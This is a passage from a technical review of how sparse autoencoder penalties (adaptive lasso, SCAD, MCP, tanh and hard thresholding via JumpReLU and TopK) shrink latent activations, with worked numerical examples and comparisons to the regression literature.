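Part of that gap reflects the AEN-SAE's worse fit, since even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter than its input. Without shrinkage, the ratio should be roughly the square root of the explained variance. That is 0.951 for TopK, almost exactly the observed ratio, but 0.924 for the AEN-SAE, well above the observed 0.876. The AEN-SAE therefore probably still shrinks its activations. The squared term is unlikely to be the main cause if λ₂ was near 0.0001, the value that Chaudhry and colleagues carried over from Pythia to Llama, because it would then reduce an isolated activation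 by only 0.02%.

The ratio is a crude measure. On the synthetic data with overlapping atoms, it was at least 0.996 for both designs, even though they left a third to a half of the variance unexplained. All inputs in that data share a large common component, which the decoder's offset can partly reproduce regardless of the latents. Refitting the activations on frozen latents, as Gao and colleagues and Bal did, would be a better test.

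Judging by the weight formula, shrinkage should remain. Latents outside the top 5% cannot have a running average above the reference, so at least 95% of latents have a weight of 1 or more. For a given λ₁, their L1 penalty is at least as strong as in a standard SAE. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that some shrinkage remains, but call it negligible because the minimum weight is so small. With γ = 0.5, however, no latent can reach the minimum of 0.01. Its running average would have to be 10,000 times the reference, but that average itself counts toward the reference. On Llama, the reference is a mean over about 6,550 latents, so no latent's average can exceed about 6,550 times the reference.

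Their oracle theorem does not settle the question either. It concerns an idealized version with unclipped weights, a fixed dictionary and exact minimization in place of the one-step encoder. It also assumes that the running averages converge to those of the ideal code, which amounts to assuming a good initial estimate. It recovers the set of latents that are useful anywhere in the data, whereas an interpretability researcher wants to know which latents belong to a particular input. In the limit, the L1 penalty on all useful latents vanishes, so only the requirement that activations be nonnegative can set any of them to zero on a given input.

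### Penalties that adapt to each activation

The AEN-SAE appears to be the only SAE with weights modeled on the adaptive lasso, but other researchers have used penalties whose slope falls as an activation grows. *Replacing the L1(feature_activations) penalty function with L1(sqrt(feature_activations))* describes an SAE trained on Pythia 70M with a penalty on the square root of each activation. This SAE had lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than the L1 version.

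The slope of that penalty is λ/(2√h), so a strong activation shrinks less than a weak one even within the same latent. In the running example, exact minimization gives 4.77, 2.70, 1.61 and 0. The drawback is that the solution jumps from 0 to 1 as the least-squares value passes 1.5, whereas the adaptive lasso's solution changes continuously. Zou criticizes penalties of this kind because such jumps make predictions unstable.

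In image reconstruction, *Learning Spatially Adaptive ℓ1-Norms Weights for Convolutional Synthesis Regularization* (2025) uses weights closer to Zou's than those of the AEN-SAE. It keeps the dictionary fixed and uses neural networks to estimate a separate L1 weight for each atom at each position in the image.

Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues suspected that shrinkage was partly why their SAEs preserved less of the language model's performance than they had hoped. In *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*, they used a penalty proportional to the hyperbolic tangent of the activation. This penalty rises like the L1 penalty near zero and then levels off, so it barely shrinks strong activations.

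## Penalties that level off: SCAD and MCP

The adaptive lasso uses an initial estimate to decide which coefficients to penalize lightly. A concave penalty instead has a slope that falls as the coefficient grows in magnitude, so it shrinks large coefficients less. The two best-known concave penalties in regression are SCAD, from Fan and Li's 2001 paper, and MCP, from Zhang's 2010 paper.

### Three requirements and what they mean for the slope

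Fan and Li want the estimate of a coefficient to have three properties:

- It is nearly unbiased when the true coefficient is large.
- It is exactly zero when the least-squares value z is small.
- It changes continuously with z.

As before, a positive solution under a penalty p lies where the slope of the criterion is zero:

θ + p′(θ) = z

Each requirement is a condition on the left-hand side, θ + p′(θ). If p′(θ) is zero for all large θ, a large z gives θ̂ = z, so large coefficients do not shrink. If the lowest value of θ + p′(θ) is above zero, any z below that value gives an estimate of zero, because the criterion then increases for all θ > 0. For continuity, the lowest value must occur at θ = 0. If it occurs at some larger θ₀, no solution lies between 0 and θ₀, and the estimate jumps across the gap as z grows.

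Sparsity and continuity together require the penalty to have a positive slope at zero, again called λ. They also limit how fast the slope can fall. Since θ + p′(θ) cannot drop below λ, the slope at θ must be at least λ − θ. With λ = 1, an estimate of 0.4 must have been shrunk by at least 0.6. A continuous rule therefore has to shrink coefficients that only just pass the threshold, but it can leave large ones unshrunk.

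No penalty of the form λ|θ|^q meets all three requirements. Its slope is λqθ^(q−1):

| Power | Slope near zero | Slope at large values | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| q > 1 | 0 | keeps growing | sparsity and near-unbiasedness |
| q = 1 | λ | λ | near-unbiasedness |
| 0 < q < 1 | infinite | falls toward 0 | continuity |

For q below 1, θ + p′(θ) falls from infinity to a minimum as θ increases from zero, then rises, so the minimum is not at zero. This is why the square-root penalty's solution jumps from 0 to 1 in the running example.

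### The two penalties

SCAD stands for "smoothly clipped absolute deviation". It starts with the slope of the L1 penalty, keeps it up to λ, and then lowers it steadily to zero:

- p′(θ) = λ for θ up to λ
- p′(θ) = (aλ − θ)/(a − 1) for θ between λ and aλ
- p′(θ) = 0 for θ above aλ

The constant a must be larger than 2. For orthonormal atoms and positive z, the solution is

- max(z − λ, 0) for z up to 2λ
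- ((a − 1)z − aλ)/(a − 2) for z between 2λ and aλ
- z for z above aλ

Fan and Li recommend a = 3.7. They assumed the coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance aλ, and computed the expected squared error for different values of a. With fewer than 100 coefficients, the error was lowest near 3.7, though it varied little with a. In their simulations, this fixed value worked about as well as choosing a from the data.

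MCP, the minimax concave penalty, has no flat stretch at the start. Its slope falls in a straight line from λ to zero:

p′(θ) = max(λ − θ/γ, 0)

This γ is a constant of the penalty, unrelated to the relative reconstruction bias. For γ above 1, the solution is max(z − λ, 0)/(1 − 1/γ) for z up to γλ, and z beyond that. Zhang divides the squared error by 2n and scales every predictor to length √n. Dividing the response and the predictors by √n turns his criterion into the one used here, with the same λ.

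With λ = 1, the running example becomes:

| Least-squares value | Lasso | SCAD, a = 3.7 | MCP, γ = 10 | MCP, γ = 3 | MCP, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.44 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.59 | 2.22 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As γ grows, MCP approaches the L1 penalty, and as γ shrinks, it approaches a penalty on the L0 count. (Zhang writes at one point that a larger γ brings more concavity, but his formula for the maximum concavity, 1/γ, gives the opposite.)

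A smaller γ removes more of the bias but makes the estimate less stable. The estimate is zero at z = λ and equals z at z = γλ, so it has to rise faster than z in between. It rises by 1.5 for each unit of z when γ = 3, and by 3 when γ = 1.5. In this range, noise in z is multiplied by the same factor.

MCP is also closely related to the adaptive lasso. *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* describes it as an optimally weighted L1 penalty. Its value at θ is the minimum of w|θ| + ½γ(λ − w)² over all weights w between 0 and λ. Lowering w below λ reduces the first term but increases the second, so the minimizing weight is smaller for larger coefficients. Fitting with MCP therefore chooses the weights and coefficients together, without the initial estimate that the adaptive lasso needs.

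### The price is several local minima

A concave penalty may make the criterion nonconvex. For a single unit-length atom, the squared-error term has curvature 1 and MCP subtracts at most 1/γ, so there is one minimum for any γ above 1. But if two atoms have a positive inner product ρ, exchanging one for the other changes the reconstruction less, so the curvature in that direction is only 1 − ρ. The criterion is then convex only if 1/γ is at most 1 − ρ.

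When atoms overlap strongly, removing the bias conflicts with keeping a single minimum. For example, if ρ = 0.9 and the input is exactly two units of each atom, the lasso with λ = 1 gives both atoms a coefficient of 1.47. MCP with the same λ and γ = 3 has two equally good minima, (3.8, 0) and (0, 3.8). Each leaves out an atom that is present in the input, and the starting point can determine which one the search drops. Raising γ to 11 makes the criterion convex again, but both coefficients are then only 1.55, barely closer to 2 than the lasso's.

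MCP keeps this conflict as mild as possible because its slope falls in a straight line. If a penalty starts with slope λ and stops shrinking coefficients at γλ, its slope must fall from λ to zero over a distance of γλ, an average rate of 1/γ. A straight line falls at that rate throughout, while any other shape must fall faster somewhere. SCAD with a = 3.7 stops shrinking coefficients at 3.7λ, but its slope stays at λ at first and then falls at a rate of up to 1/2.7, or 0.37. MCP with γ = 3.7 stops at the same point, and its slope falls at a rate of 0.27.

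In an overcomplete dictionary, some combinations of atoms cancel exactly, so the squared error has no curvature in those directions and no finite γ makes the criterion convex. Zhang relies on a weaker condition, "sparse convexity", which requires the criterion to be convex only on each set of atoms up to a certain size.

### Ways to find a good minimum

Earlier theory for concave penalties guaranteed that some local minimum had the oracle property. Zhang objects that this does not help an analyst find which local minimum has it. He proposes an algorithm called PLUS and calls its combination with MCP "MC+". PLUS starts with all coefficients at zero and a very large λ, then follows a continuous path of candidate solutions until it reaches a least-squares fit at λ = 0. For MCP and SCAD, the path consists of straight segments, each of which takes about as much computation as a step of LARS. The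 path can turn back and pass the same λ more than once. MC+ uses the first solution the path reaches at the chosen λ, which is not always the global minimum.

Zhang proved that this solution selects exactly the right variables with high probability, without the irrepresentable condition. The proof assumes that small sets of predictors are far enough from linearly dependent, that λ is large enough to keep out noise, and that every true coefficient exceeds γλ. The penalty does not shrink coefficients this large, so they leave no signal in the residual for false variables to fit.

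The local linear approximation, which Fan and Lv attribute to a 2008 paper by Zou and Li, needs only a lasso solver. It replaces the penalty on each coefficient with its tangent line at the current estimate ĥⱼ. The slope of that line, p′(|ĥⱼ|), acts as a weight, so each round minimizes

½‖x − Dh‖² + Σ p′(|ĥⱼ|)|hⱼ|

The tangent to a concave penalty never lies below it, so no round can increase the original criterion.

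The example in which a false fifth atom overlaps with all four true ones shows how this differs from repeating the adaptive lasso. Starting from the lasso estimate, SCAD with a = 3.7 and λ = 1 gives:

| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 | False atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 3.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After one reweighting | 4.93 | 2.19 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.09 |
| After two | 5 | 2.44 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
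| Limit | 5 | 2.59 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The adaptive lasso dropped the third true atom because it gave that atom a weight of 1/0.60, or 1.67, whereas SCAD's weights never exceed λ. SCAD also shrinks the first two true atoms less, which removes most of the signal that caused the false atom to be selected. MCP with γ = 3 also excludes the false atom, and its final coefficients are 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.

Analysts can also use coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time with the thresholding rules above. In *A Short Note of Comparison between Convex and Non-convex Penalized Likelihood*, Du (2025) timed this method on simulated data with 200 observations of 1,000 predictors, ten of which had a coefficient of 1. It took an average of 31 seconds for the lasso, 86 for SCAD and 92 for MCP, and converged less steadily for the two concave penalties. But SCAD and MCP selected the right number of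 variables without losing accuracy. The lasso estimated the coefficients best at λ = 0.12, where it selected far more than ten variables, and it selected the right number only when λ was above 0.35.

### Zhang's selection experiment

Zhang compared the lasso, SCAD and MCP on 300 observations of 200 predictors, with 100 repetitions. He chose groups of correlated predictors. 10, 20 or 40 predictors had true coefficients of 0.5 or −0.5, and the noise had variance 1. He computed the SCAD and MCP solutions with the PLUS algorithm.

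The first comparison uses the "universal" penalty level √((2/n) log p), a standard threshold for keeping out noise, which is 0.188 here. The table shows how often each method selected exactly the right variables:

| True variables | Lasso | MCP | SCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 77% | 71% |
| 20 | 9% | 87% | 62% |
| 40 | 0% | 81% | 27% |

The lasso selects exactly the true variables less often as their number grows, and better tuning helps only when there are few of them. With the fixed λ that gave the most exact selections, its success rate rose to 88% for 10 true variables but was still only 1% for 40. For 40 true variables, MCP's success rate was 83% and SCAD's was 45%.

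SCAD's weaker results may be partly due to the settings. Zhang chose γ based on the largest correlation between predictors, and it averaged 2.69. MCP therefore stopped shrinking estimates at about 0.51, almost exactly the size of the true coefficients, so noise put many estimates just below that limit. If SCAD's limit was the same, its penalty was about 1.6 times as steep as MCP's just below the limit, so it shrank those estimates more.

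The difference between SCAD and MCP nearly disappears when λ is chosen to make the coefficients as accurate as possible. With 40 true variables, the total squared error of the coefficients was then 0.161 for SCAD, 0.167 for MCP and 0.502 for the lasso.

### Concave penalties in sparse autoencoders

A non-exhaustive literature search found no SAE trained with SCAD or MCP. The nearest match is the AEN-SAE of Chaudhry and colleagues, which takes its weights from the adaptive lasso. But SAE researchers have tried other concave penalties, which the table compares with SCAD and MCP for a latent activation h. The last column gives the exact solutions for the running example with λ = 1.

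| Penalty | Slope at zero | Slope at large h | Bias of strong activations | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | λ | 0 above 3.7λ | vanishes | 5, 2.59, 1, 0 |
| MCP, γ = 3 | λ | 0 above 3λ | vanishes | 5, 3, 1.5, 0 |
| Square root, λ√h | infinite | λ/(2√h) | fades slowly | 4.77, 2.70, 1.61, 0 |
| Power 0.2, λh^0.2 | infinite | 0.2λ/h^0.8 | fades | 4.94, 2.92, 1.88, 0 |
| Logarithm, λ log(1 + h) | λ | λ/(1 + h) | fades | 4.83, 2.73, 1.62, 0 |
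| Hyperbolic tangent, λ tanh(h) | λ | about 4λe^(−2h) | practically vanishes | 5.00, 2.99, 1.92, 0 |

A standard SAE cannot reproduce these solutions exactly, because changing the penalty does not change the encoder. A ReLU is linear above its threshold, whereas the MCP rule changes slope at γλ. The penalty can only reduce the pressure toward small activations during training.

To calculate how much of that pressure remains, we replace the L1 term λE‖h‖₁ in the formula for the relative reconstruction bias with the average of Σhᵢp′(hᵢ). This average equals the penalty itself for L1, but only q times the penalty for a power penalty with exponent q.

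Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, lowered the exponent gradually, a method they call p-annealing. They had found in early experiments that training with a small exponent from the start tended to get stuck in local optima. Their SAEs therefore trained with the ordinary L1 penalty for the first 10,000 steps, after which the exponent fell steadily from 1 to 0.2. At each change, they adjusted λ so that the total penalty on recent batches stayed the same. Since the shrinkage term is the exponent times the penalty, it should end at about a fifth of its original size. (Their loss uses the length of the reconstruction error instead of half its square, which changes the scale of λ but not this argument.)

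They tested the method on small language models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello, where researchers can check latents against the position on the board. The relative reconstruction bias of SAEs with p-annealing was about 0.98 in chess and 0.80 in Othello, which was about as close to 1 as that of Gated SAEs and closer than that of standard SAEs. SAEs with p-annealing also matched Gated SAEs on coverage, which measures how well the best single latent detects each property of the board. Gated SAEs preserved more of the model's ability to predict moves in some chess comparisons, but they need about 50% more computation per forward pass.

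The evidence for the logarithmic penalty is less encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the L1 penalty on four real data sets. On activations from a Pythia language model, it gave a slightly lower reconstruction error, 45.1 compared with 46.2, but used more active latents, an average of 58.2 compared with 38.2. On text embeddings, it used fewer latents, 56.0 compared with 61.9, but had a slightly higher error. It was better on both measures only on images of handwritten digits. These results do not show how much the activations shrank.

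Lu and colleagues also prove that the loss of an SAE with d dimensions can have 2^d local minima for some inputs, even if the directions of its atoms are fixed and orthonormal. Their proof also covers the L1 penalty, because the SAE in their example learns the scale of each atom. SAE training is already non-convex with an L1 penalty, so switching to a concave penalty sacrifices less than it does in regression. Still, the experience of Karvonen and colleagues suggests that a strongly concave penalty makes training harder.

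The tanh penalty comes closest to SCAD and MCP. The penalty, (A/B) tanh(Bh), has a continuous exact solution as long as A × B is below about 1.3. In Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and colleagues report that the tanh penalty improved the trade-off between the number of active latents and the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret. Many more of them were active on a large share of the data, in some cases over 10% of it.

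Jermyn and colleagues suspected that penalizing strong activations might itself be useful, because it discourages latents that are active all the time. In the simplest version of this idea, a strong enough tanh penalty would also remove such latents, but it did not. They varied both constants over a wide range without solving the problem, and set the method aside.

Later results suggested that the frequent latents were less of a problem than they had seemed. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) compares a standard SAE and a Gated SAE, both with just under 40 active latents per input. The Gated SAE had 4,998 latents active on more than 0.1% of the data, while the standard SAE had 360. In a blind rating of 100 latents from these and TopK SAEs, the researchers saw no clear difference in interpretability. They concluded that frequent latents are a common result of reducing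 shrinkage and cause problems mainly when many latents are active on each input. The tanh penalty might therefore have been less harmful than it first seemed, but the comparison did not include it.

By January 2025, the team was using the tanh penalty again. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a training setup that combines it with the JumpReLU activation, so the encoder no longer shifts the activations either. The penalty's strength rises from zero throughout training, so the SAE starts with an easier problem, as in p-annealing. The team had not extensively tested each choice separately, so it is unclear how much the tanh penalty contributes.

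With the suggested settings, and in the scaling used here, the penalty is 10 tanh(4h), where h is the activation multiplied by the length of its decoder column. Its slope is 40 at zero, 0.05 at h = 1 and practically zero at h = 2. A clearly active latent therefore adds about 10 to the loss however strongly it activates, so the tanh penalty is practically a penalty on the L0 count. For an isolated atom, the exact solution would set least-squares values below about 4.5 to zero and leave larger ones unchanged.

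## Hard thresholding and fixed counts of nonzero coefficients

The SCAD and MCP penalties level off gradually as a coefficient grows. The L0 penalty is the extreme case, because it adds the same λ for each nonzero coefficient, regardless of its size. It leads to a thresholding rule that doesn't shrink the surviving values. Two common SAE encoders, JumpReLU and TopK, apply versions of this rule.

### From the L0 penalty to best subset selection

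For orthonormal atoms, the criterion again splits into one problem per coefficient. We look for the θ that minimizes ½(z − θ)², plus λ if θ is not zero. Setting θ = 0 costs ½z². Every nonzero θ has the same penalty, so the best of them is θ = z, which costs λ. Keeping the coefficient is therefore cheaper if ½z² > λ, which gives

θ̂ = z if |z| > √(2λ), and 0 otherwise

This is hard thresholding. With λ = ½ the threshold is 1, and the running example becomes 5, 3, 2 and 0. With λ = 1 the threshold is 1.41, and the result is the same. (Fan and Li write the strength of the penalty as λ²/2, so that the threshold is λ.)

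Other penalties can produce the same hard-thresholding rule. Fan and Li mention a smoother one, whose slope decreases linearly to zero at the threshold. When the squared error is multiplied by ½, their penalty must also be halved to give the stated threshold, and the halved penalty is MCP with γ = 1.

Best subset selection fixes the number of nonzero coefficients, k, instead of a penalty for each. When the atoms are orthonormal, including an atom at its least-squares value z lowers the squared error by z², regardless of which other atoms are in the model. The best subset is therefore the k atoms with the largest |z|. In the running example with k = 3, these atoms account for 25 + 9 + 4 of the input's squared length and leave a squared error of 0.64. Hard thresholding gives the same solution for any threshold between 0.8 and 2. Sorting the atoms by |z| replaces the search through all subsets,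 but this shortcut depends on the atoms being orthonormal.

### The risk for a single value

For orthonormal atoms, hard thresholding gives the same code as a fully refitted lasso whose λ equals the threshold. It therefore makes the same trade-off, with less bias for large values and more noise when the true value is zero. Donoho and Johnstone derived exact formulas for the mean squared error of hard and soft thresholding, as Fan and Li recount. Let z be normal with mean µ and variance 1, and let t be the threshold. Let φ be the standard normal density and P the probability that z lies between −t and t, so that the rule returns zero. The mean squared errors are

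- Hard: µ²P + (1 − P) + (t − µ)φ(t − µ) + (t + µ)φ(t + µ)
- Soft: µ²P + (1 + t²)(1 − P) − (t + µ)φ(t − µ) − (t − µ)φ(t + µ)

For t = 2, they give:

| True value µ | Soft thresholding | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 1.02 |
| Very large | 5 | 1 |

With standard normal noise and a threshold of t = 2, the noise exceeds the threshold in absolute value 4.6% of the time. When the true value is zero, hard thresholding keeps the full noise value in these cases, and its square is at least 4. Soft thresholding keeps only the part above 2, which is usually small. For a very large true value, the squared bias of soft thresholding is t² = 4. The two rules have equal mean squared error at a true value of about 1.7.

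Which rule has the lower total error depends on the number of true zeros for each very large value. With a threshold of 2, hard thresholding has the lower error when there are at most 16. With a threshold of 3, that limit rises to about 312, because the higher threshold removes most of the noise without affecting the large values. With soft thresholding, the same increase in threshold would raise the squared bias for each large value to 9.

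### The jump at the threshold

Hard thresholding fails Fan and Li's continuity requirement. With a threshold of 2, a measurement of 1.99 gives an estimate of 0, and one of 2.01 gives 2.01. If the true value is exactly 2 and the noise has variance 1, the estimate is zero half the time and averages 2.8 otherwise, but is never between 0 and 2. Soft thresholding has a larger error at this true value, but a small change in the measurement changes its estimate only slightly.

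An estimator can have the oracle property and still have this weakness. Fan and Li illustrate the property with an example by Hodges, which hard thresholds the mean of n observations at n^(−1/4). As n grows, the estimate of a zero mean becomes exactly zero, and any fixed nonzero mean is estimated as well as without the threshold. Fan and Li write that the estimator loses nothing away from zero. That is true for each fixed mean in the limit, but not for means near the threshold. With 10,000 observations of variance 1, the threshold is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. If the true mean is 0.1, the estimator returns zero half the time, and its mean squared error is about 50 times that of the plain average. For a true mean at the threshold, this ratio grows with n.

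For a fixed k, the jump occurs when one atom replaces another. Suppose the least-squares values are 5, 3, 2.01 and 1.99, and k = 3. Raising the last value by just over 0.02 removes the third atom and brings in the fourth at full strength. Hastie and colleagues note that, for predictors in general, the fitted values of best subset selection also jump when the response crosses a boundary between active sets, whereas those of the lasso change continuously because of its shrinkage.

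### Iterative hard thresholding for correlated atoms

When atoms overlap, the inner product of an atom with the input includes contributions from the other atoms, so the k largest inner products may belong to the wrong ones. Iterative hard thresholding corrects for this step by step. Starting from h = 0, it repeats the update

h ← the k largest entries of h + Dᵀ(x − Dh), with the rest set to zero

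where "largest" refers to absolute values. The term Dᵀ(x − Dh) is a gradient step on ½‖x − Dh‖². It adds to each coefficient whatever part of the residual its atom can explain.

To see the method at work, take an input made of three orthonormal atoms with values 5, 3 and 2. Add a false atom that has an inner product of 0.4 with each of them. With k = 3, the updates are:

| Update | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | False atom |
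|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 2.68 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 4.17 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The first update selects the false atom because its inner product with the input is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is larger than the third true atom's. The resulting code represents part of the input twice, and later updates remove the excess. The fifth update reaches the true code, and further updates leave it unchanged. Any code the method converges to has no shrinkage, because the residual is perpendicular to every active atom, as in least squares.

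The method does not always find the best subset. In the earlier example where the false atom overlaps with all four true atoms, it selects the first two true atoms and the false one, which gives a squared error of 2.80, while the best three atoms give 0.64. Best subset selection is NP-hard, so a method this fast can be expected to fail sometimes.

*Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing* (2008) gives a condition that rules them out. Roughly, and after a suitable rescaling of the dictionary, the squared length of Dh must be within one eighth of that of h for every code with at most 3k nonzero entries. If h is the true code, h_k its k largest entries and e the noise, the error after m updates is at most

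2⁻ᵐ‖h_k‖ + 5(‖h − h_k‖ + ‖h − h_k‖₁/√k + ‖e‖)

The first term halves with every update. The second stays constant and depends on the noise and on the true code's entries outside the k largest. If the true code has only k nonzero entries and there is no noise, the second term is zero and ten updates reduce the bound to about a thousandth of the code's norm.

These constants are conservative. In the running example with k = 3, the omitted value of 0.8 alone puts the floor at 6.3, which is more than the length of the code, yet a single update finds the best subset. The condition on the dictionary is also hard to meet. For k = 16, it must hold for every set of 48 atoms. If all pairs in a set had the same positive inner product, it would have to be below about 0.003. For 48 randomly oriented atoms in 256 dimensions, the squared length of Dh is typically about 0.3 to 2 times that of h, depending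 on the code. The guarantee therefore does not cover a dictionary like the one in Chaudhry and colleagues' synthetic test, even when its atoms are uncorrelated. The method may still work there, as it did in the table with inner products of 0.4.

### JumpReLU and TopK as thresholding rules

JumpReLU is hard thresholding restricted to positive values, with a learned threshold for each latent. Separate thresholds are useful because latents that receive more interference or fire more rarely need higher thresholds to prevent false activations.

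The TopK encoder keeps the k largest of the values W(x − c), where c is the decoder's offset, and sets the rest to zero. If W = Dᵀ, this is the first update of iterative hard thresholding applied to x − c, as long as the k values largest in magnitude are positive. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so training starts at W = Dᵀ and can improve on it. For the four atoms in the table above, which are linearly independent, a suitable W would recover the true code in one pass. But when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, no matrix can undo the overlap between atoms for every input, so a TopK SAE can still make the kind of mistake the first update made.

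On any single input, TopK also applies a hard threshold, which lies between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest values. This threshold changes from input to input, whereas JumpReLU's is fixed after training.

Both rules pose a problem for gradient descent. In TopK, the gradient passes through the selected latents as if the selection were fixed, and the unselected latents get no gradient from the reconstruction error. A JumpReLU threshold has no useful gradient, because moving it slightly changes nothing unless a value lies right at the threshold. Researchers therefore use an approximate gradient for the threshold, such as a straight-through estimator, which treats the jump as smooth in the backward pass.

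### Whether the downward bias is gone

The rescaling argument that links the L1 penalty to overall shrinkage in ReLU SAEs gives a reason to expect no such shrinkage from hard thresholding or a fixed count of nonzero coefficients. Multiplying all activations by a common factor changes the squared error but not the L0 count (for JumpReLU, if the thresholds are multiplied by the same factor). If the loss is the squared error, with or without an L0 penalty, no common rescaling of the activations can improve the reconstruction at a minimum of the loss. The argument fails for a JumpReLU SAE trained with a penalty on the size of the activations, though the tanh penalty in Anthropic's setup is nearly flat for strong activations.

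The refitting tests by Gao and colleagues and by Bal confirm this for TopK, since re-estimating the activations did not raise them on average. Gao and colleagues did not run the test on JumpReLU, so the argument for that encoder relies on the formula and the loss.

Their other comparisons measure the overall improvement from TopK. On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same number of active latents. It also did better than ProLU, another name for JumpReLU, and about as well as Gated SAEs. At 128 active latents, its advantage over ReLU grew with SAE size.

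Gao and colleagues also found signs that TopK latents fire less often on the wrong inputs, as expected if shrinkage causes false selections. They used an automated method to describe each latent with short text patterns, then checked how well the patterns predicted when the latent fired. The share of activations that the patterns predicted was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar sparsity. The share of predictions that were correct was only slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure. This does not establish that shrinkage is the cause, because TopK also removes weak activations, which may be the hardest to explain for other reasons.

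For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, Gao and colleagues report that it is sometimes better to train with a weak penalty and apply TopK or JumpReLU afterwards than to reach the same sparsity with a stronger penalty. Belloni and Chernozhukov use the same idea in variants of post-lasso that drop the smallest lasso coefficients before refitting. A weak penalty causes little shrinkage but keeps extra variables, which a hard threshold then removes.

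### Dead latents and a rigid budget

A latent that is never among the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it may never recover. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning that they had not fired in 10 million tokens. They reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Dead latents also occur without hard selection. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE by Templeton and colleagues, from a generation of SAEs that used an L1 penalty, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

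TopK has to keep the same number of latents for every token, a problem that JumpReLU avoids. With k = 3, TopK keeps three latents when the values are 5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, though two of them may be noise. It also drops the 2.5 when the values are 5, 4, 3 and 2.5. A threshold of 1 would keep one latent in the first case and four in the second. Gao and colleagues think that requiring exactly k latents per token is probably suboptimal, and would prefer to limit the average number.

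TopK SAEs also overfit to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues kept more latents at test time, the reconstruction error improved for values slightly above k and then became much worse. Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold at test time did not help, and did worse than TopK beyond the training k. Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second loss term, for example the reconstruction error with 4k latents, weighted by 1/8. The SAE then worked over the whole range of k, and equally well with a fixed threshold, but reconstruction at the original k was slightly worse.

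### Adding a soft penalty to TopK

The L1 penalty may still be useful if it doesn't shrink the selected activations. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) tested this on SAEs for image models in *Beyond the Hard Budget*. In a standard TopK SAE, the reconstruction error doesn't penalize high values in latents that just miss the selection. Jacquier and colleagues wanted each latent to be strongly active where it is selected and close to zero elsewhere.

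Their first penalty is proportional to the L1 norm of a − z, where a is the vector of latent values after a ReLU and z is the code after TopK selection. The two are equal for a selected latent, so their difference is zero however large the activation is. In the running example with k = 3, a is (5, 3, 2, 0.8) and z is (5, 3, 2, 0), so the penalty is λ × 0.8. Its slope is λ for the fourth value and zero for the others. An ordinary L1 penalty would be λ × 10.8 and would push all four values down equally.

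Exempting the selected latents from the penalty protects their values only from its direct effect. A latent uses the same encoder weights on every input, so a change that lowers its value on inputs where it is not selected could also lower its value on inputs where it is selected. This effect was small for an SAE with k = 64 on the image model CLIP, where the average size of the selected activations barely changed while the unselected ones fell. When Jacquier and colleagues applied the L1 penalty to selected latents too, reconstruction deteriorated much faster as λ increased.

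The second penalty is the ratio of the L1 norm of a to its L2 norm, ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂. Doubling all the values leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty does not shrink the code as a whole. Instead, it raises selected values above ‖a‖₂²/‖a‖₁ and lowers those below it. In the running example this threshold is 3.58, so the penalty raises the 5 and lowers the 3, the 2 and the 0.8. The measured activations changed in the same way, with a higher peak and a faster decline after it.

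Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on three image models and two data sets. They measured interpretability with a monosemanticity score, the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, weighted by how strongly they do so. These are the mean scores on the ImageNet data set with k = 64:

| Image model | TopK alone | With L1 on unselected latents | With L1/L2 ratio |
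|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |

The L1 penalty on unselected latents raised the mean score in all 18 combinations of model, data set and k, with gains from slight to large, and never lowered the share of variance explained by more than 0.001. One weakness of the score is that it measures similarity with the same image model that the SAE is meant to explain, but a check against human labels supports the result. With k = 32 on the supervised model, the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class rose from 24% to 38%.

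Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one input in the training batch. Otherwise, the penalties would push down latents that are never selected, with no reconstruction error to counteract them. Without this restriction, the number of dead latents in one CLIP SAE rose from 40 to 2,514.

The penalties also made the SAEs less dependent on the k used in training. When Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents than in training, the error of the standard TopK SAE rose, but with either penalty it stayed almost flat, probably because the additional latents had values near zero and added little to the reconstruction. When they kept fewer, only the ratio penalty helped, because it had concentrated more of the code in the strongest latents. All these tests used image models, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to language models.

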